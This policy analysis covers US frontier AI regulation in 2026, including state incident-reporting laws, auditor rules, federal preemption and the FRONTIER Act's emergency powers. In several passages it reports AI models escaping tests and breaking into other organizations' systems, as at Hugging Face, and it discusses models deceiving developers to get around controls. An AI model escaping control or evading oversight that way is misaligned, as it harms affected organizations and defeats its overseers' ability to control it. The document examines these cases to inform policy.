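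The Commerce Department had lifted the export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models by 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and future releases, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Officials obtained these commitments within three weeks and without an AI safety statute, but they did not tell other developers what would trigger the same treatment.

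The rules haven't become clearer since. The department never enforced a Biden-era export control on the weights of advanced models and formally removed it in November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### The Pentagon's ban, and emergency powers

The Pentagon used its purchasing powers against Anthropic for placing too many restrictions on the military's use of its Claude models. Anthropic had refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two statutes.

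The two courts disagreed because the statutes define that risk differently. The California judge found that one statute requires sabotage or subversion by an adversary, which didn't describe a company enforcing its contract terms. The other is broader. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions may have been noble, but said that the law is about "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

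The government could use its purchases to improve safety, for example by buying only audited models. But officials decide how to use this power, and in 2026 they used it to impose a ban on Anthropic as punishment for keeping safeguards the company considered important. The ban covers work for the Pentagon, so Anthropic can still sell to other customers.

Emergency laws fit frontier AI less well. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions after declaring an emergency, but the threat must come largely from abroad and the transaction must involve a foreign interest. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to demand safety reports, is mainly meant to get companies to supply what national defense needs, and it doesn't clearly let officials keep a dangerous model off the market.

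### When is it enough to act after the harm?

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with safety rules on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

Lawsuits work well when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because a company that expects to pay for accidents will choose its own precautions. This favors liability for AI, since developers know far more about their models than any agency does. But the advantage is smaller than in most industries, because even developers can't reliably check whether a model will behave as they intend.

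Developers' limited ability to pay damages is a reason to use regulation for the worst harms. Suppose a $100 million precaution lowers the chance of a $2 trillion disaster by 1 in 10,000. It is worth taking, because it prevents an average of $200 million in harm. But if the developer could pay at most $400 billion, the precaution saves it an average of only $40 million in damages, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to spend the money. For smaller companies, the same problem arises with much smaller disasters. Character Technologies is already in bankruptcy proceedings, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

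A developer may also escape a lawsuit because nobody traces the harm to it. If the developer in the example had a 50% chance of going undetected, its expected saving would fall to $20 million. Hugging Face couldn't identify the model behind the July break-in until OpenAI came forward. According to The Free Press Journal, Florida cited reports in its September motion that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had been involved in tens of thousands of security incidents, only a handful of which were public at the time.

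Lawsuits are usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after someone has been harmed, while a regulator has to inspect careful companies too. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so supervising them would cost little compared with supervising restaurants or trucks.

Clayton's claim that existing law can deal with AI is therefore reasonable for moderate harms with an obvious victim and a solvent developer, although the victim of a break-in may still struggle to prove fault. The claim fails for disasters too large for any company to pay for and for harms that only the developer knows about. Shavell concluded that lawsuits and regulation often work best together. For example, a duty to report incidents would make it harder for developers to escape lawsuits while letting them choose most of their own precautions.

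## What do state laws require, and can Washington set them aside?

Three states have passed laws that require frontier developers to report serious incidents. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York followed with the RAISE Act in December, and Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. Unlike the Accord, these laws carry penalties. The Trump administration wants Congress to override state laws like these and has tried to weaken them in the meantime.

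### Three laws from one template

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader frontier AI bill in 2024. He objected that it set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in risky settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A year later he signed the narrower SB 53 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

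New York's original RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes with legislators, and in March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced most of the text with California's wording and cut the penalties. Illinois also based its law on California's but added a yearly audit.

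The table compares the laws as they appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for those whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds |
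| What they publish | A safety framework (large developers) and a report on each new model | Same | Same, plus a summary of each audit and a redacted copy of the auditor's report |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent risk |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
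| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration, 1 January 2028 for the framework and audits |

All three laws focus on "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

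A large developer's framework has to explain how the company tests for such risks, what it does about them, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer also has to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using its models internally.

The penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, so it is unlikely to deter anyone by itself. A public lawsuit by a state attorney general might worry a company more, especially one that sells its models to banks and hospitals.

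California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers. In California, if an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

### When a company breaks its own rules

The laws require a large developer to write its own framework and follow it, but they don't specify how safe a model has to be. The attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't comply, so a promise that would have been voluntary under the Accord becomes enforceable. Unlike the FTC in a deception case, the attorney general doesn't have to show that the promise mattered to customers.

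The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law was due to take effect (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as High for hacking ability. The group said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's intentions, and that the company hadn't put them in place.

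OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only if a model combined High hacking ability with the ability to work on its own for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The dispute exposes a weakness in the law, which lets a company write its own rules and make them vague. The company can also loosen them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers have a reason to promise less, since they can be fined for breaking a strict promise but not for failing to make one.

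A company can limit its legal exposure by keeping some commitments voluntary. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Companies have good reason to do this, since they may want to try ambitious policies without risking a fine each time one fails. But the law may then not cover their most ambitious promises.

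The published frameworks have at least made it easier to compare companies, as the Future of Life Institute's reviewers did. But SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it reviews its test results when deciding whether to release a model, and doesn't specify which results should prevent a release.

### Would the Hugging Face break-in count as an incident?

Only California's law was in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The law may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in, because its definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow.

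If someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or a developer loses control of its model, the event counts only if it leads to death or injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the damage there was far below the $1 billion threshold.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes behavior during a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's models did get around its controls, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But a prosecutor would have to show that the models did so by deceiving OpenAI, so the company could reasonably have argued that it had nothing to report.

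New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines wouldn't help. A 72-hour deadline doesn't apply to an event that the company doesn't have to report. The definition would have to include serious escapes and break-ins that cause little harm, because they are often the best warning of worse ones.

### California's plan for outside verification

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

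Her law, AB 1405, regulates audits of whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state law. From 2029, anyone who sells such audits in California must be on a state register. An auditor can't check its own earlier work or take a job where a financial interest would likely affect its judgment. It also can't assign anyone who, within the past year, had significant responsibility at that company for the work being audited, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). The audit report must describe any problems and how to fix them, and the state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules.

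SB 813 creates a more demanding, voluntary status for auditors, called an independent verification organization. To qualify, an auditor must show the state that it can assess and measure the risks of an AI system. In its analysis of an earlier draft, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called these bodies "effectively super-auditors" that could judge whether a model goes beyond minimum compliance. They could therefore catch weak safety rules that an ordinary compliance audit would pass.

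But neither law requires an AI company to buy an audit. SB 813 relies on the threat of lawsuits instead. If someone sues a company over harm caused by its model, the company's audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, as Mondaq quotes it. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's records and the hospital sues for negligence. The developer could cite its audit as evidence of reasonable care, and the hospital could reply that the auditor missed the flaw that let the agent delete the records.

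An early draft offered companies much more by having courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The presumption would have encouraged more companies to seek certification, but it would also have made a lenient certifier very valuable to them. The final law reduces that danger but gives companies less reason to get certified. A company may even avoid an audit for fear of giving a future plaintiff a list of its faults.

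Illinois addresses this problem by requiring audits. The auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer still chooses the auditor, but it has to publish the redacted report within 30 days of receiving it and send a copy to the state. The Accord requires none of this. However, the Illinois auditor mainly checks compliance with the statute, so a weak framework could still pass.

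Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California laws because national and international auditing standards are still developing, and that OpenAI supported them. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered state officials to put them into effect about a year early. Mondaq gives two dates for opening the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The December date fits better with moving the laws forward by a year.

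Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November on stronger measures, including outside verifiers stationed inside frontier companies, a "kill switch" checked by the government, and incident reports extended to cases where a developer loses control of a model. The last would close much of the gap that the Hugging Face case exposed.

### Washington's campaign against state AI laws

Congress nearly blocked these laws before any of them passed. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which didn't need 60 votes in the Senate. Senators then tried to make the ban a condition of receiving broadband money, and a compromise to shorten it to five years collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

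The vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Even Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the effort to pass the ban, voted to remove it once it was clear he had lost. But many Republican governors and attorneys general had also objected to the ban, and an attempt to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill failed later that year.

Trump then acted without Congress, ordering the Attorney General on 11 December 2025 to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It is separate from the Super Intelligence Task Force that the Justice Department announced in November 2026. The order also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome and to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. This was the money left in a $42 billion program after paying for the networks.

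The order didn't stop states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, eight days after the order, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois followed in July.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would set a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "fifty discordant ones". Under the proposal, archived as AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), states could still enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children, decide where companies may build data centers, and set rules for their own use of AI. But they could not regulate AI development, which the White House considers an interstate matter with implications for foreign policy and national security.

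If Congress followed this proposal, it would probably override most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 without replacing them. The White House didn't ask for published safety frameworks, incident reports or audits. Its main request on frontier models was that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand them. It also opposed creating any new federal body to write AI rules.

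### Why an executive order can't override a state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, treaties and laws passed by Congress override conflicting state law. An executive order or agency rule can override state law only if Congress gave the president or the agency the necessary power. No statute clearly gives the president power over the safety of frontier models, so Trump can order his lawyers to sue California but can't cancel SB 53 himself.

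The order also asked the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, to look for ways to override state laws. In 2017 the FCC repealed its own net neutrality rules, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, and tried to stop states from passing theirs. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that the FCC couldn't block state rules, because it had disclaimed the authority it would have needed. California's net neutrality law later survived a challenge by internet providers. An agency that has little power to regulate frontier developers would face the same difficulty if it tried to stop states from regulating them.

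The broadband conditions are open to challenge too. The Supreme Court allows Congress to attach clear conditions to federal grants if they relate to the purpose of the money and don't amount to coercion, but officials can't freely add their own. A state could argue that a safety framework for AI models is unrelated to laying cables in rural areas.

### What a court would ask

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer that states can't interfere with that commerce too much, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. A judge hearing a commerce clause challenge to SB 53 would first ask whether the law favors local companies over those from other states. It doesn't, since its thresholds are the same for everyone and several of the developers with the heaviest duties are based in California.

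The government would have to rely instead on the law's effects outside California. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged a California law that banned the sale of pork from farms that confine breeding pigs in very small pens. Almost all of these farms were in other states. The Supreme Court let the law stand, rejecting the argument that a state law is nearly always invalid if it controls conduct in other states.

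A court can still strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Such a burden would be hard to show for SB 53, because publishing a framework and reporting incidents don't stop a company from selling its model anywhere. A stricter law would be easier to challenge. If Illinois ordered a developer to stop training a model in Texas, for example, the developer could argue that Illinois was making a decision for the whole country.

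A free speech challenge may be more promising. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and dealt with hate speech and misinformation. The judges thought this forced the companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. An AI developer could argue that an assessment of catastrophic risk is also an opinion. The state would reply that it is asking for facts about a product, as it does in many other industries. The state's argument seems stronger for incident reports, which go to officials in confidence, than for a published framework.

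The early court cases involved other kinds of AI law. xAI sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argued that the law exposed its trade secrets and forced it to speak, but in March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. In April the Justice Department joined xAI's challenge to a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. The department argued that the law violated equal protection because it made companies guard against unintended discrimination while allowing them to discriminate to increase diversity. That argument wouldn't apply to SB 53, which doesn't mention discrimination.

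### Are there really fifty conflicting regimes?

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is strongest for AI law in general. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, on subjects including hiring, chatbots and deepfakes. A small company that sells hiring software in 20 states may have to follow several sets of rules.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is much weaker for frontier safety. The three laws share the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same definitions of catastrophic risk and of an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common state model. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the same laws as part of an "emerging patchwork", mainly because Illinois goes further than the others. But no state forbids what another requires,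 so a developer can comply with all three by writing one framework, reporting incidents within 72 hours and hiring one auditor a year.

The states also prepared for a federal law. California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois would let federal rules replace more of its own, but only if those rules also required independent audits.

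The state laws could still diverge. New York has created an office that can write additional reporting rules, and California has to review its definitions every year. If California required registered auditors and Illinois required different qualifications, a company might have to pay for two audits of the same controls. Voters in Ohio can also fairly object that they have no say in a California law that shapes how companies treat models used in Ohio. State officials lack the classified information that helps federal agencies judge some hacking and weapons risks.

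But these are arguments for a good federal law, and Congress hasn't passed one. Meanwhile, the states are trying out different versions of the same idea. California's emergency services office must publish yearly summaries of incident reports starting 1 January 2027. If the first summary is nearly empty despite the events of 2026, that will suggest California's definition of an incident is too narrow, and Congress could avoid copying that definition.

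It's hard to measure how much one state's AI law improves safety, because a developer that improves its safeguards to satisfy Illinois will probably use them everywhere, leaving no state without them for comparison. Speed limits are easier to study because researchers can compare road deaths in states with different limits. State trials of AI laws are more useful for learning whether officials can handle the reports, whether there are enough qualified auditors, and how companies exploit vague wording. Illinois has the most ambitious trial, but its first compulsory audits aren't due until 2028. If Congress overrides the state laws in 2027, that trial will end before it produces any results.

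## What would a narrow federal law require?

The narrow proposals in Congress mostly apply the duties in state laws nationwide and add a last-resort power to stop a model. A developer would have to write a plan for the gravest risks, test its models, hire an outside auditor and report serious incidents to the government. Some proposals also protect whistleblowers, since an employee may know about a danger that the company never showed its auditor. The proposals differ mainly on who could stop a model, what evidence they would need, and whether stronger state laws would survive.

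The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It grew out of their broader draft from June, the Great American AI Act, which would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Industry, civil-society and labor groups all opposed that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

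### Three tiers of developer

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties grow with its size, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents |
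| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly compliance audit, register with the government |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed body to judge whether its safeguards are good enough |

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks. This could fix a weakness in the state laws, which let a developer protect itself by promising very little. The maximum penalty for most violations would be $1 million, but each day would count as a separate violation, so a developer that failed to report an incident for 30 days could owe $30 million.

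The Under Secretary could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less computing, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may eventually be dangerous. Congress would then have to pass another law to cover it.

### How safe is safe enough?

The yearly audit would check only whether a developer follows its own framework. A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate.

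The verifier would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold bad findings from the government. A verifier could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. Neither rule applies to the Accord's auditors.

The bill's standard for adequate safeguards is looser than it sounds, because a developer meets it if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $3 trillion in benefits but has a 5% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $500 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if the developer had skipped a $1 billion precaution that would have halved the chance of disaster. A better standard would also require the developer to take every precaution worth its cost.

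The bill also doesn't clearly require a developer to do what the verifier recommends. The developer has 14 days to describe the changes it plans, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether they are enough. A developer can be fined for refusing access or failing to file these documents, but the bill lists no fine for leaving a danger unfixed. The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap by regulation.

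Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms would risk vouching for a frontier model. But the immunity is so broad that the law would have to rely mainly on the threat of losing a license to keep verifiers careful.

The bill has no whistleblower section. Any member of the public, including an employee, could report an incident to the Under Secretary in confidence, but the bill would not stop the company from firing an employee it identified as the source.

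### The emergency order

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, with the same thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request.

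To extend the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order based on written findings. The order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires new findings. Violating either kind of order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but generally couldn't challenge a provisional one until a final order followed. A Secretary with weak evidence or a political grudge could therefore take a company's best model off the market for more than six weeks before a judge considered the evidence. The power to act without a judge's prior approval would be valuable in an emergency, but Congress could keep that power and amend the bill to let a judge review each order within days after it takes effect.

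The word "imminent" may not limit the Secretary's power much either. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Since a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material, the Secretary could argue that a risk is "present" even if the disaster is years away. A court might reject that reading because it makes "imminent" almost meaningless, but Congress could avoid the dispute by writing a clearer definition.

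The emergency order would be the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use export controls if they gave another reason, such as the risk of foreign espionage. The law therefore might not prevent a repeat of June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Anthropic's models.

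### Would stronger state laws survive?

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws.

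This preemption is much narrower than the June draft's. According to Lori Trahan's office, the change persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer group, to support the bill. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far but asked for further improvements.

But the preemption in the July bill has no end date. At a panel on 1 December, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, criticized a three-year ban on state rules, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The three-year limit comes from the June draft, and his argument is stronger against the July bill, which would keep states from responding to new risks in these areas until Congress changed the law.

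Trahan proposed a different approach on 19 November. Her rewrite would make the federal duties a minimum and let more protective state laws stand, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. She has published a summary but not the full text.

Under the rewrite, Illinois could keep its audits and California could respond to an incident that Congress hadn't anticipated. But companies would lose much of what they hoped to gain from the bill. In July, Trahan promised them "a single, clear national standard to build on", in a statement published by Jay Obernolte's office.

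### Anthropic's draft

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's own bill, which the company has privately given to members of Congress. The bill contains all six of the common duties and powers, including protection for whistleblowers. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists.

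The government could block a model only if it created a near-term, foreseeable danger of a disaster that would cost more than $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

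The thresholds are close to those in the FRONTIER Act. The important difference is that a judge would have to agree before the government could act, which would make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike. Getting the judge's approval needn't be slow, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. But the judge would have to assess technical evidence under great time pressure, and might hesitate to rely on a forecast to stop a product that millions of people use.

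### A break-in that does little damage

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test, breaks into another company's computers and copies some files, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. Nobody is hurt, and the cleanup costs a few million dollars. What would each bill require?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would probably have to report the break-in. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident even if it causes no harm, whereas the state laws require a death or injury. The developer would have 72 hours to report it from when it had good reason to believe the incident had happened. It could argue that it never lost control because the agent was doing the hacking task it had been given, but that would be hard to defend once the agent had left the test environment.

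The report would go to the Under Secretary, who could order an extra assessment if the developer was in the very large tier. State attorneys general could also ask to receive incident reports. But the bill doesn't require the developer to tell the company whose computers its agent entered. This is a serious omission, since Anthropic's models breached three organizations, and two of them hadn't noticed.

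The public would learn little from the incident reports, because the FRONTIER Act would keep them confidential and provide only anonymized yearly totals, starting in 2028. Yet when the bill was introduced, its co-sponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said of the July escape, "This is exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors," according to Lori Trahan's office.

It is harder to say whether the emergency power would apply. A few million dollars in damage is far below the $1 billion threshold, but the Secretary would have to consider what the model might do next. If the developer had lost track of running copies, or planned to continue the test without fixing the flaw, the break-in could be good evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer had shut down the test and secured the model, an order would be much harder to justify, though the loose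 wording might still let the Secretary issue a provisional one.

Anthropic's draft requires developers to report "major" incidents, so what they must report would depend on how the bill defines them. Baker Botts reports that the draft borrows language from California's recent AI laws. If it also borrows SB 53's definition of an incident, the developer might not have to report this break-in. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that a disaster was foreseeable in the near term, so it would have little chance of stopping a model that the developer had already contained.

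### Senator Kennedy's shutdown switch

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a much simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to build in a way to shut it off. The company, not the government, would control the switch. Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to the Turkish news site Anews.

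Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing such a broad requirement, which might apply to search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy rejected the idea because another study could further delay action.

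Congress could meet part of Paul's objection by defining an advanced model narrowly, perhaps with a computing threshold. But a hospital's prescription software might run on a frontier model, so shutting down the model could disable the software. A good shutdown law would need a plan for customers who depend on the model.

Companies can already turn off models on their own servers, so the main benefit of Kennedy's bill would be to make sure the shutdown switch works in an emergency. The switch wouldn't help if a thief had copied the model or the developer had released its weights. The bill also relies on the company to use the switch, even when a shutdown would be very expensive. California Democrat Ted Lieu's planned AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring.

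### What companies and investors want

Khan (2026) reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework on 2 June, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore both accept some federal law for frontier models.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that government should punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating how companies develop it. It also wants federal law to override state rules. The firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money, became two of the main backers of Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates who share this view. The group had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

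Meta concentrated on state elections and by February 2026 had committed about $65 million to groups that support candidates friendly to the AI industry. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Opponents of stricter rules had far more money at that point than Anthropic had given to the other side, but the final totals for the November elections may be much higher.

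The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, also wants a single national standard. Its chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, so it is weak evidence of what state laws cost. It also covers state AI laws in general, while the FRONTIER Act would displace only a small part of them.

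### Do large developers want rules that burden rivals?

Critics often accuse large AI companies of supporting safety rules because small competitors can't afford to follow them. David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, made this charge against Anthropic in October 2025. When a company or industry bends regulation to its own advantage, economists call it regulatory capture.

Compliance costs smaller companies proportionally more. Suppose audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year. A developer just inside the FRONTIER Act's large tier, spending $1 billion over three years, would pay about 3% of its AI budget, while one spending $20 billion a year would pay 0.05%.

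Even so, the thresholds make the charge weak as it applies to start-ups. The FRONTIER Act requires a safety framework or an audit only from companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI. Only very large developers, almost certainly including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would have to hire a verifier, which is probably the most expensive duty.

The lowest tier is more of a concern because it has no revenue or spending threshold. The bill counts the computing used both in a model's original training and in later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a particular purpose). A start-up that fine-tunes a large open-weight model might therefore count as a frontier developer and have to publish a report and meet the 72-hour deadline. Congress could prevent this by counting only the start-up's own computing.

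The FRONTIER Act's large tier would also leave out a laboratory that spends billions on research but sells nothing, because it wouldn't have the necessary revenue. Anthropic's framework from June, on which its bill builds, would cover a developer that earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would put duties on a potential rival before it had a product, but there is a good safety reason to do so, since the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing.

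A stronger version of the capture argument concerns what large developers would gain for themselves. Anthropic's draft would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would also keep most federal agencies from suspending a model, months after one of them forced Anthropic to take two models offline. These provisions may be good policy, but legislators should examine them more skeptically because the company that drafted them would benefit.

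The election spending also doesn't fit a simple account of regulatory capture. Meta and Brockman would have little reason to fund opponents of safety rules if all large developers expected those rules to protect them from competition.

### The civil-society letter

On 16 September, 20 organizations and five individuals sent Senate leaders a letter listing their minimum demands for an AI law. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter.

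They wanted government, not AI companies, to set binding safety standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and closer examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally. They asked Congress to set a minimum standard and let states go further. They called whistleblower protection worthwhile but didn't make it one of these conditions.

The FRONTIER Act would meet the demand for audits and partly meet the demand for government standards, since the Under Secretary would set requirements for safety frameworks. As introduced, it would not meet the demand on state laws. Trahan's rewrite would largely meet that demand, which helps explain why the change could win over some safety groups but reduce industry support for the bill.

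### Why the Senate talks stalled

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, tried to negotiate a bipartisan bill. They never published a text, and accounts differ on whether their draft would have let the government block a model.

The clearest description comes from a Reuters report of 11 September, summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The version of the bill then under discussion would have legally required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could have challenged the decision in federal court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

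The negotiators hadn't yet agreed how much power the government should have, so an earlier or later version may have been weaker. A government power to block a model after officials found it dangerous would resemble the FRONTIER Act's emergency order, while making developers wait for officials to finish testing before every release would be an approval requirement.

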